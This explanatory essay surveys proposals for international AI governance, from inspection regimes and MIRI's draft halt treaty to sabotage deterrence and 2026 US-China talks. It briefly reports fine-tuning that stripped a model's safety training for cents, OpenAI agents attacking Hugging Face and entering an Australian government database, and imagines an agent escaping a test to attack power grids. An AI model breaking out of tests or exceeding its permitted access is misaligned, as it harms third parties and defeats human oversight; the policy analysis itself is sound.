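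Those agents might write software for customers, search for flaws in a foreign power grid or design the next model. A rule that limited only training would allow all three. Models can also give better answers if they use more compute on each question, so a model that seemed safe when tested with little compute may be much more capable when someone runs it with more.

To monitor this, inspectors would have to know about every copy of a model's weights. Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to keep the weights inside known data centres and watching those centres closely. This could work for a company that doesn't release its models' weights.

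### Open-weight models

Inspection could not work for an open-weight model, because nobody can recall the copies. Gomes reports that Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, and free software lets people run smaller ones on an ordinary computer.

Larger models need better equipment, but not much of it. If a developer compresses a model with 500 billion parameters to one byte per parameter, it takes up 500 gigabytes. A single server with eight H100 chips has 640 gigabytes of memory, so it can hold the model. Even a treaty that required monitoring of every group of 16 chips would not cover that server.

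The new owner can also remove the model's safeguards. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers undid much of a model's safety training with ten examples, for less than 20 cents. They did this to one of OpenAI's closed models, through a service the company offered its customers, so closed models have the same weakness. But OpenAI can close a customer's account, while nobody can cut off access for a person who runs a model at home.

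Gomes would build safeguards into chips rather than ban open-weight models, so that people could share models widely while the hardware checked how they used them. Many countries cannot afford to train their own models, and if they lose legal access to open ones, their companies may turn to smuggled chips or unregulated foreign services that inspectors can't see. Safeguards in chips may be a good long-term solution, but they would not affect the millions of chips already in use.

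For now, an inspectorate would have to act before a developer published a model's weights. It could require tests and ask the developer to keep a dangerous model private. If a country outside the agreement published a similar model, the inspectors could do little more than warn people how dangerous it was.

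## What other international arrangements have been proposed?

An inspection agency would let companies keep building stronger models as long as they followed the rules. Some researchers think that is too lenient and want development to stop. Others would move development into a single international laboratory, count on governments to sabotage each other's most dangerous projects, or help democracies get ahead and negotiate afterwards. These proposals differ partly because their supporters disagree about how hard advanced AI will be to control.

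### A halt led by the United States and China

In late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on building superintelligence until most scientists agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported doing it. The statement did not explain how a ban would work. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, tried to fill in the details that November. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Aaron Scher, David Abecassis and colleagues, contains 15 articles of treaty text with notes on the precedents for each. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents it as one example of such an agreement, and the draft describes its numbers as guesses that negotiators would have to revise.

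| Activity | Size | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Training a new model | 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it on site |
| Training a new model | Below 10²² FLOP | No restriction on size |
| Further training of an existing model | Above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Owning AI chips | More than the equivalent of 16 H100s in one group | Only in declared, monitored data centres, within 120 days |

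The ban on new models starts at a hundredth of California's compute threshold and a tenth of the EU's. It would have outlawed the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Companies could keep running the models they already had. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody can predict at what size a model becomes dangerous, and the mistake of setting the limit too high might be irreversible.

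The draft would also restrict research, because a limit on compute gets weaker as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, an ability that takes 10²⁵ FLOP now would fit under the 10²⁴ limit in about two years. An analysis that MIRI published in December 2025 suggests that the compute needed to catch up with existing models might fall 60-fold a year, which would shorten that time to less than seven months. Members would ban or closely monitor work on more efficient training, on training spread across many small sites and on better AI chips. Research on specific uses such as medical diagnosis could continue.

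American and Chinese officials would enforce this by interviewing people who used to do the restricted research, tracking where they work and placing auditors in some organisations. The draft estimates that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, few enough for intelligence services to follow many of them. But it also says that a few people with ordinary computers could work on a new approach to AI unnoticed.

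An Executive Council would run the agreement. At first only the United States and China would belong to it, and each could veto the decisions of its technical staff. Members would normally respond to violations with sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort they could sabotage, seize or bomb AI hardware, even in countries that had never joined, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but would first have to hand over or disable its large groups of chips. The remaining members could still attack a country that left and then tried to build a superintelligence.

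Under MIRI's draft, a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site needs the agreement of every Council member, so China or the United States could block an inspection on its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention is stricter, because a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the OPCW's executive council vote to stop it. MIRI's draft partly makes up for this weakness by giving both governments all the data that the technical staff collect and leaving them free to use their own spies and satellites.

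The halt has no end date and might last for decades. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting it once alignment researchers have had years of success, experts agree that their methods would work on a superintelligence, and governments can prevent misuse and theft. Even then, they would want development to resume in a cautious project the whole world could monitor. Amendments to the draft require the Council's unanimous consent, so either the United States or China could prolong the halt even after scientists were satisfied.

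### Is a halt worth its price?

If Yudkowsky is right that present methods would produce a superintelligence that kills everyone, a halt is worth almost any sacrifice. Scher and colleagues argue that a 10 per cent chance of extinction would be enough to justify one, since nuclear regulators act on risks that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. A halt would also give governments time to prepare for unemployment and concentrated power.

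Scher and colleagues list their proposal's drawbacks. People would lose any benefits of stronger AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might leak secrets, and investors would lose money. A government could also abuse its new powers to watch chips and researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse for freedom, because between 1 and 10 people might control the first superintelligence. That reply depends on superintelligence being both close and controllable. If progress stalled by itself, the world would have accepted surveillance it didn't need.

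A halt in only one country would achieve little. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped without policing anyone else, they estimate that the next country might need a couple of years to catch up. MIRI argues that a coalition could hold back non-members if it controlled advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. The chip supply chain is concentrated enough to make this plausible if both countries take part.

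Scher and colleagues argue against waiting to pause until AI is clearly dangerous, as many people would prefer, because inspectors can check whether somebody is training a new model much more easily than what an existing one is working on. Once existing models can do a large part of AI research, a ban on training is no longer enough. They judged that models had not obviously reached that point in August 2025. This now looks out of date, since METR later found that AI help was making Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast. A halt that began today would also have to limit what companies do with the models they already have, so it would be more intrusive than the one MIRI designed.

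### A pause button and a slower schedule

Governments could also build the means for a halt before deciding whether to use it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would combine limits built into chips, records of who owns them, and laws on their production and export. Officials would set the rules, block violations in advance where they could, and audit the results, much as tax authorities withhold tax from wages and check the accounts later.

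A pause would need a threshold to trigger it, and Al Ramiah and colleagues cite two that are common in regulatory proposals: a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, or a data centre capable of 10²⁰ operations per second. A data centre of that size has about 100,000 H100s and could finish a 10²⁵ FLOP run in around three days, but one with 3,200 H100s would fall far below the speed limit and still finish in three months. To catch such runs, a pause would therefore need to cover much smaller sites. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that experts lower the compute limit whenever a new model matches an older one with less compute. They acknowledge that some of the hardware isn't ready and that governments may not want to use it.

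Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) would have an agency like the IAEA oversee a legal limit on compute. Chips would report their use directly to the agency, which could lower the limit as algorithms improved. The plan would halt AI development above the limit and require inspection of everything below it.

*AI 2040*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, proposes a milder arrangement, which Axios' *First look* (2026) describes as a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China. Several companies in several countries would move gradually towards superintelligence, disclosing everything except their models' weights so that outsiders could check their work. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without the deal. The AI Futures Project calls the plan a recommendation, not a prediction.

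Semafor reports that people who want faster AI progress have dismissed the fear behind the plan. A slowdown is also harder to verify than a stop, because inspectors must judge what pace is too fast. The time available may be shrinking too. On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project forecast that an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly design better ones, would probably come in 2027. Eight days later it proposed slowing companies down by changing how they use their compute.

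### One laboratory for the world

Ian Hogarth, a British technology investor, warned in the *Financial Times* in April 2023 that "God-like AI" could make humans obsolete or destroy them. Longreads' *We must slow down the race to God-like AI* (2023) summarises the essay as a plea for companies to cooperate, do more alignment research and accept some government oversight. The essay also proposed "the Island", a highly secure laboratory without access to outside networks, where researchers would try to build such systems. Governments would ban all other attempts, and companies could sell products based on the research only after the researchers had proved them safe. Two months later the British government chose Hogarth to lead the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute.

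Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested a gentler version in 2025, with an international research centre for AGI modelled on the physics laboratory CERN. An agency like the IAEA would watch for unsafe projects elsewhere, and a body representing many countries would help decide how to use the results. This would give governments more influence but leaves open whether Google would have to close its own frontier laboratory.

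Private laboratories are the main difficulty. If they kept operating, the joint project would be another competitor, and probably a slow one. If governments shut them down, those governments would have to compensate some of the world's most valuable companies or fight them in court, and persuade their best researchers to work for an international civil service. Hogarth at least confronts this problem, because his Island makes sense only as a monopoly.

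However, researchers with a monopoly could spend an extra year on safety without losing the race to a competitor. Governments could also require a joint AI laboratory to get fresh approval before each larger training run. Belfield points out that CERN's members built a series of ever larger particle accelerators in this way, deciding on each one separately.

CERN is a poor model for deciding who should own an international AI laboratory's results, because its founding convention rules out military work and requires it to publish its findings. A laboratory that published the weights of a frontier model would make them available to any hacker, while one that kept them secret would have to decide which governments could have a copy. Belfield thinks the military value of AI and the risk of theft make a joint American and Chinese project "neither feasible nor desirable".

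Supporters could answer that Americans and Russians kept running the International Space Station together after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. But neither country could use the station to disable the other's power grid. A laboratory limited to safety research would be easier to agree on, and several governments could start one without China, but it would not affect the race between private companies. The Island might make more sense at the end of a halt, when the private projects would already have stopped. Scher and colleagues' plan for lifting the halt includes a very similar project.

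### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that the great powers can already restrain each other without a treaty. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation; Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang, who was then head of Scale AI, which supplies training data.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If the United States were close to building a superintelligence, China would have to worry that the Americans would lose control of it, or keep control and use it to dominate China. Either outcome would threaten China's survival, so China would have a strong reason to disable the project first. If American leaders expected this, they would have little to gain from starting. The same reasoning would restrain China. The name comes from mutual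 assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return.

They describe a ladder of increasingly drastic actions:

1. Spy on a developer's messages, devices and buildings.
2. Secretly spoil the training, for example by corrupting data or making chips fail more often.
3. Openly use cyberattacks against the data centre or its power supply.
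4. Bomb the data centre or the power station.
5. Attack many data centres, or threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which governments deter one another from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage rival projects. They expect that governments would rarely need to go beyond cyberattacks. An advantage of MAIM is that governments need not care about alignment to take part, because fear of a rival would be reason enough to sabotage it. They argue that a voluntary moratorium would collapse because militaries want the same abilities, such as hacking, that are supposed to trigger it. They also oppose an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, since China could see the site from space and would not wait for the project to succeed.

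MAIM depends on governments being able to detect a dangerous project in time, stop it, and avoid starting a war. The evidence for each is mixed.

According to MIRI's draft, data centres with more than 100,000 H100s are hard to hide, and intelligence agencies can probably find those with about 10,000. Spies may learn even more. Hendrycks and colleagues think a single unknown flaw in the iPhone or in the messaging service Slack would be enough to spy on most AI companies, and Christiano's account of recent thefts from OpenAI and Anthropic suggests they are right that the companies' security is poor.

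But a rival can know where a data centre is without knowing what it is used for. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working about 100 times as fast as a person. From outside, the data centre running those copies could look much like one that answers customers' questions. A rival without a well-placed spy might not notice them until it was too late, or might attack a harmless company by mistake.

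Attacking a data centre would delay an AI project, perhaps for a long time if chips were scarce, but the attacker might have to do it again. The owner could keep copies of the model's weights elsewhere and resume work on other chips. Attacks on Iran's nuclear programme had a similar problem. Stuxnet, a computer worm that the United States and Israel reportedly created, destroyed many of Iran's centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them and eventually enriched far more uranium than before. The bombing of its nuclear sites in 2025 did much more damage, but afterwards nobody outside Iran could verify where its enriched uranium was.

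Hendrycks and colleagues make a good case that a country could not simply put its data centres underground. Construction would take three to five times as long, the total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars, and rivals could sabotage the project before it opened.

Sabotage also can't deter a developer who doesn't know it happened. Training runs often go wrong for innocent reasons, which Hendrycks and colleagues consider useful cover for an attacker, but a developer who blames a software bug will fix it and try again. If the attacker reveals the sabotage, it loses the benefit of secrecy. Corrupting the training of a very capable model could also make its behaviour less predictable, and so cause the accident that the attacker wanted to prevent.

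Nuclear deterrence has a fairly clear line because everybody would recognise a nuclear attack, but no comparable event marks the point at which an AI project becomes intolerable. MAIM also requires a government to attack before its rival has attacked anyone, which makes it closer to preventive war than to Cold War deterrence. American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, before China had a bomb, and decided against it. Attacking a Chinese data centre today would mean attacking a country with hundreds of nuclear warheads.

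Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the standoff could escalate out of control. They want governments to explain their escalation ladders to each other, build data centres far from cities, agree not to fortify them and allow inspections, possibly by AI systems that report only whether a site is keeping the rules. They also mention a joint off-switch. These are sensible precautions, but they would require much of the negotiation that MAIM was supposed to make unnecessary. MIRI's draft includes the same kinds of threats of attack, but governments would first agree on what counts as a violation.

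MAIM is therefore more convincing as a description of what frightened governments might do than as a plan for keeping them safe. It does give them a reason to negotiate, because a rival is less likely to bomb data centres it is allowed to inspect.

### Democracies first

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei argued for an "entente", in which a coalition of democracies would secure the supply of advanced chips, keep them from adversaries and use powerful AI to gain a clear military and economic advantage. The coalition would then offer to share the benefits with countries that stopped competing with it. In September 2026 he also called for an agreement with authoritarian states, rather than relying only on outcompeting them.

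Belfield has the most detailed design for an allied project. It would be a partnership between the American government, its allies and the leading AI companies. He compares it to the programme that built the F-35 fighter, in which the United States led and allies received work and technology according to how much they paid. The partners would begin with one shared data centre and one frontier model. If that went well, they would build a larger data centre with each new generation of chips.

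Private companies would keep their property and could profit from the results. But chipmakers would sell their newest chips to the partnership first, and eventually perhaps only to the partnership. Companies could then join it, build smaller models or adapt its models. They would use those models through a central service, or a licensed company in each country would receive a copy of the weights. The US government would probably have the first and fullest access and make the final decisions. Allies could complain or leave, and those that control parts of the chip supply chain would have some leverage.

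Belfield compares the allied partnership with a purely private project and a purely American government one. He ranks it first for legitimacy, safety, avoiding a race, keeping the peace and preventing misuse. He ranks it second on security, behind the American government project, and last on feasibility. These are his own judgements, but the reasoning is clear. A president could not easily use the project for a surprise attack if a dozen governments and companies had to know about it. With a comfortable lead, the partners could also spend longer on testing.

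Some of Belfield's practical case has weakened since he made it in 2024. He expected that the largest data centres might become too expensive for companies, so governments would have to share the cost. The biggest cloud companies' enormous capital spending in 2026 suggests they can manage without public money for now. He also admits that the F-35 became notorious for delays and overspending. Protection against foreign spies would slow the work further, because staff might have to give up their phones, work in windowless rooms and pass intrusive background checks.

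China would still be outside the partnership, and Belfield would negotiate with it only in the last of five phases. Before that, the partnership could show China redacted safety tests and evidence that its members had no secret training runs. He argues that this would reassure China without giving away the partnership's lead. But a country that expects to lose a race can accept the winner's dominance, make a deal or use threats. Hendrycks and colleagues explain in their account of MAIM why it might choose threats.

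If Scher and colleagues are right that China is about six months behind, the partners could spend at most six months on extra safety work before losing their lead. That might be enough to fix a known fault, but probably not to solve alignment. Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China is more likely to shorten the lead than lengthen it.

The idea of negotiating later from a position of strength has little historical support. The Baruch Plan failed even though the United States was then the only country with nuclear weapons. Supporters of an allied lead can reply that chips provide more leverage than uranium did, because China cannot yet make the best ones in large numbers. That is a fair point, but it is also a reason to negotiate now, while chips still provide that leverage.

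### What each arrangement assumes

| | Trust between the United States and China | Time | Danger of AI itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | Enough to admit inspectors and take decisions together | Enough to agree before AI can do most AI research | Extreme: nobody can yet build a superintelligence safely |
| Joint laboratory | Enough to share the most valuable models and secrets | Several years to build it while other projects wait | High, but manageable without a race |
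| Sabotage | Very little, but each must understand the other's warnings | Enough to spot a project and disable it | High enough for governments to risk a war |
| Allied lead | Almost none at first, much more later | A lead long enough to spend on safety | Manageable by a careful leader |

Underestimating the danger of superintelligence could do more harm than overestimating it. If superintelligence turned out to be easy to control, a ten-year halt would delay new medicines and economic growth, and people would die who might have lived. If it turned out to be very hard to control, an allied project that won the race to build it could cause a catastrophe, however democratic its members were. Someone who is unsure therefore has a reason to favour delay, but also to ask whether a particular plan would produce it, because a treaty that one side secretly broke could leave the less careful side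 in the lead.

Governments could start counting the chips in their own countries before they settle that argument. They would need to know where the chips are whether they wanted to halt AI, share it, threaten a rival's projects or lead an alliance.

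## Why have states not agreed on a common response?

Two governments can both want careful AI development and still end up racing each other. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, explains how this can happen without either side being foolish or malicious. It also helps explain why, in 2026, the United States and China agreed to warn each other about AI accidents but announced no limits on their own developers.

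### The race as a game

Suppose the United States and China must each decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to race towards superintelligence or hold back. The table gives each outcome an illustrative value for each country.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 3 each | United States 0, China 4 |
| United States races | United States 4, China 0 | 1 each |

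If China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 3 by holding back and 4 by racing. If China races, the United States gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. Racing is therefore better for the United States whatever China does, and the same reasoning applies to China. Both race and get 1, although each would have got 3 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to hold back would not solve it, because each country would still gain by breaking the promise.

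Now suppose AI is so hard to control that a country racing alone would probably hurt itself, so its payoff is only 2. If China holds back, the United States now does better by holding back too, and vice versa, so mutual restraint is stable. But mutual racing is also stable, because a country that holds back while its rival races still gets 0. This version is called a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but may each run off after a hare.

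In a stag hunt, the outcome depends on trust. If the United States thinks China will hold back with probability p, its expected payoff is 3p from holding back and 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, from racing. Holding back is therefore better only if p is above one half.

Inspection can help even when a country that races alone gets a payoff of 4. Suppose both countries have agreed to hold back, which gives each a payoff of 3. A country that cheats gets 4 if nobody notices, but if inspectors catch it, the other country starts racing and both get 1. If the probability of detection is d, the expected payoff from cheating is 4(1 − d) + d, or 4 − 3d. This is less than 3 when d exceeds one third, so inspectors can deter cheating even if they miss almost two thirds of it.

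But violations have to be detected quickly. If a violation is found so late that the cheater keeps part of its lead and still gets a payoff of 2, the chance of detection has to exceed one half to make compliance the better choice. If the cheater still gets 3, even certain detection gives it no reason to comply.

The model treats each country as a single decision-maker, although companies do most of the racing and domestic politics limits what a president can promise. It leaves out third countries, which might catch up while the other two hold back, or be harmed by an accident they had no part in. It also allows only two choices, while real governments can compete on products and cooperate on safety.

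The model also treats the two countries as equal. If American officials expect to win a race, they might value racing at 3.5 instead of 1. They would then prefer racing to any agreement, and better inspectors would not change their minds.

Finally, the countries play only once. If they played every year, a cheater would gain 1 in the first year and then lose 2 in every later year, which is one reason long-standing rivals often keep agreements. Those later losses would not deter a government that expects the first superintelligence to settle the competition for good.

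### Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen

After Trump visited Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026, Fox News asked him whether the two countries might agree on AI guardrails. He said he wanted some guardrails but that agreeing on them was "a little hard" "when we are competing with each other", which is a fair description of the prisoner's dilemma. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reproduces the interview and the Chinese foreign ministry's announcement on 19 May that the two leaders had agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI.

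Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a narrower purpose of sharing good practice to keep "non-state actors" from obtaining the models. This is the easiest aim for the two governments to share, because neither gains if terrorists or criminals obtain a dangerous model.

At the first official meeting on AI between the United States and China, in Geneva in May 2024, the Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, the Chinese objected to American chip controls, and the two sides produced no joint statement. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, argue that the meeting failed partly because the United States sent technical experts while China sent mainly diplomats and political officials. Six months later, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons.

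The new talks began in September 2026, during a round of trade negotiations in the United States. China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Afterwards, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the governments would hold talks on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

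The White House named the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026) and said that Xi and Trump had agreed to use that term (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026), but Xinhua's announcement refers to artificial intelligence throughout. The two governments also promised a memorandum on preventing military crises, but ABC News judged that the summit produced no major breakthrough (*China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026).

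A channel for reporting AI incidents could prevent a serious misunderstanding. If an AI agent escaped from a test in Shanghai and began attacking American power companies, American officials who had received no warning might think the Chinese army was responsible and retaliate. Chinese officials could call promptly to explain what the agent was and how to block it. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a similar agreement in 1971, promising to notify each other at once of an accident that might set off a nuclear explosion.

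But a channel is of little use if one side does not answer. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. The AI channel also needs rules about when to use it. In mid-November, it was still unclear from public statements who would staff it or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The attack on Hugging Face shows why the rules matter. OpenAI's agents had attacked another American company, so Washington could have called it a domestic matter, but Beijing would have had good reason to want to know.

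In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue would help "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen the following week, around a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. It is unclear whether the dialogue took place in November as planned, or what it produced if it did.

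Trump and Xi did reach an understanding on military AI at the Shenzhen meeting. Bessent said on television on 20 November that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) describes the agreement as covering major decisions and notes that neither side has explained how it would work.

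Both navies have guns that can fire automatically at an incoming missile, because a sailor would react too slowly. A rule about every military decision would forbid these guns, but a rule about "major" strikes would not. "Involved" is as vague as "major", since it could mean an officer who studies each target for an hour or one who approves a new target every 20 seconds. The 2024 statement was narrower, but an officer would know what it meant.

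### The Security Council meeting

On 23 September, the day Xi's state visit began, the UN Security Council discussed what could happen if people lost control of AI. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), it was the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. France, which held the Council's presidency that month, called the meeting. It argued that the subject belonged before the Council because AI gives more people access to knowledge about biological, chemical and cyber weapons. The same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

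Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN's scientific panel, told the Council that "the dangers are real and imminent" (Reuters, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, 2026). Chief executives Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face also spoke. The table draws on Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) and, for Bengio's call for licensing, on Stanciuc's *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026).

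| Speaker | Main requests |
|---|---|
| Bengio | Licensing of frontier AI; a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them; agreements that promote AI that is safe by design |
| Altman | Common standards for measuring abilities and risks; fast reporting of incidents; secure channels for sharing newly found weaknesses |
| Amodei | Narrow agreements that every country can support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons; ways to verify commitments; common tests for misuse and loss of control; notification of serious incidents |
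| Delangue | Standards for monitoring and disclosing incidents; compulsory sharing of full records of what an agent did; more use of open-source AI |

All four wanted better reporting of incidents, which would be a modest but useful start. According to Xinhua, none proposed an agency with inspectors, although Altman had suggested one in 2023 and again in February. Amodei came closest by proposing verification. A ban on using AI for biological weapons would add little by itself, because the Biological Weapons Convention has prohibited developing them by any method since 1975. The ban would matter more if it required governments to make developers block such uses.

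Bengio and Delangue are likely to disagree about open-weight models. A licensing system would probably bar companies from publishing the weights of the most dangerous models, while Delangue sees open-source AI as a way to stop a few companies and countries from controlling the technology. His company, Hugging Face, depends on hosting open models for its business, but the concern about concentrated power is legitimate, and Bengio and the other executives share it.

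Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected a new global governance structure. He told the UN Security Council that concern about control was no reason to pause AI's development (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). He invited allies to share in the benefits of American technology instead. The Center on International Cooperation quotes his warning that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

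China's ambassador, Fu Cong, was friendlier towards the UN. He called for solidarity and for giving development and security equal weight, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report of the meeting, which includes no offer to limit China's own developers. China's support for international governance is still valuable, but China gives up little by offering it as long as the United States is certain to refuse. Russia's representative wanted each country to decide for itself how to keep AI under human control, and any international talks to proceed by consensus.

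Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, argued that the companies had warned starkly that governments could not leave preventing disaster to them. Britain would therefore put AI at the centre of its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of the largest economies.

### Britain's plan for the G20

*Burnham*, an article in the Norwegian magazine Teknisk Ukeblad, reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the General Assembly he wants Britain to be an "honest broker". Britain has competition for this role, because Norway and Finland launched their own initiative for international control of AI the day before he spoke. More than 20 countries joined it, including Germany, Canada and Ireland.

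On 30 November Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" built on four guardrails, set out in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026):

- people can tell when an AI system is going wrong, and step in
- developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly
- independent experts can check how developers manage the risks
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it

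Few people would object to these aims, which makes them easy to sign but hard to enforce. The compact does not yet name a level of danger at which a developer must stop. Before the G20 summit in Miami this month, the AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed standards, which may be more specific. A minister told Parliament that the government would announce its full priorities after the summit, according to UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

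The G20 is a sensible choice, because its members include the United States, China, India, Brazil and Indonesia, and they already meet every year. But it normally agrees its statements by consensus, so the United States could block any sentence about global rules. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, concludes that Britain needs the support of both the United States and China. Britain's position would be stronger if it had passed the AI law that its government promised in 2024. It does have expertise to offer, and Burnham says other countries can use the institute's help to check frontier models.

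### Export controls

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences for selling China the most powerful AI chips and the machines that make them. Nvidia designed slightly weaker chips for the Chinese market, and a year later the department restricted those too. Japan and the Netherlands, which make much of the chipmaking equipment, added their own controls in 2023. Trump's policy has been less steady. In April 2025 his administration blocked sales of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip, and that summer it allowed them again. In December it agreed to sales of the much stronger H200.

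US export controls on advanced chips have probably slowed China's progress. DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that the ban was a bigger problem for the company than money. But the controls also give Chinese companies a reason to buy from domestic suppliers, even when their chips are worse. Asia Times (2026) reports a consensus in China that more curbs would only push its companies towards self-sufficiency. It suits China to say this in negotiations with the United States, but it is plausible. The controls will give the United States less leverage as Chinese chips improve.

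Belfield suggested that an agreement might let China buy chips in return for accepting safeguards. Without such a trade, a limit on new training runs would preserve the American lead, which export controls helped to create, and China would have the same objection that the Soviet Union had to the Baruch Plan. American officials worry that because the lead is small, only about six months according to Scher and colleagues, selling chips to China might give away the advantage that makes China willing to negotiate.

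Rivals can restrict each other's technology and still sign treaties. From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies limited technology sales to communist countries through a committee called CoCom. During those years, the United States and the Soviet Union reached several major arms control agreements. But the Soviet Union could build its own missiles, so the treaties limited something both countries already had in large numbers. Chips are harder to deal with because the United States is withholding them, and they are also what inspectors would most easily count.

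The AI talks are also tied to the trade talks. They began within the trade mechanism, and Bessent, who handles trade with China, has been their main American spokesman. This link brings the AI talks high-level attention, but a quarrel over tariffs or rare earths (metals that manufacturers need and whose supply China dominates) could interrupt them. In September the two presidents extended their trade truce by just two months.

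### How dangerous is it to race?

Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt depends on what each government believes about the danger. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 3 to a government, while racing alone is worth 2 if it backfires and 4 if it doesn't. If officials think racing alone would backfire with probability q, its expected value is 4 − 2q. This is less than 3 only if q is above one half, so officials who take the danger seriously but think it less likely than not would still race.

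The more officials fear the risks of racing, the less inspection an agreement needs to deter them. For officials who put q at one quarter, racing alone is worth 3.5, so the detection rate would have to be above 20 per cent to deter them, rather than above 33 per cent. A shared account of the evidence, like the UN panel's, could therefore make an agreement easier to enforce as well as to sign.

So far the evidence has been slow to change minds. The American government knew about the attack on Hugging Face by September, but it still opposed any new global structure. Trump told Fox News that AI was "mostly a great thing" and talked far more about winning than about the risks. Chinese policy documents discuss loss of control more openly, and in Shenzhen Xi urged the two countries to keep AI under human control, while Trump again opposed global rules (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules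 as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). But the Chinese government may still be more afraid of falling behind in the race than of losing control of AI.

Disagreement about the danger probably does not fully explain the American position. An official could accept everything Bengio says and still doubt that the UN would handle the problem well, or suspect that China would sign an agreement and cheat. More evidence about AI would not resolve either doubt.

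### Inspectors and spies

Each government would expect the other's inspectors to spy. The inspectors might learn how a company trains its models or where its security is weak. They would also learn exactly where the important data centres are, and a government that has read American proposals to sabotage or bomb rival AI projects might fear that this information would be used to choose targets. Iran's nuclear plants were attacked even though they had been inspected, which gives governments another reason to worry.

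The history of nuclear testing suggests that states can get around some of this distrust by limiting an agreement to what each can verify on its own. In early 1963 the United States wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory to enforce a ban on all nuclear tests. The Soviet Union offered two or three, because it thought inspectors would spy. That summer the two countries and Britain agreed to ban tests in the air, in space and under water, which each could detect with its own instruments, but not tests underground. The United States and the Soviet Union did not agree to admit inspectors to each other's missile bases until 1987.

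An AI agreement could likewise begin with what satellites and intelligence agencies can already see, such as the construction of very large data centres. But after the test ban, both superpowers moved their tests underground and carried out hundreds more. An AI agreement that covered only the largest sites could similarly push developers towards smaller ones.

### Countries without frontier developers

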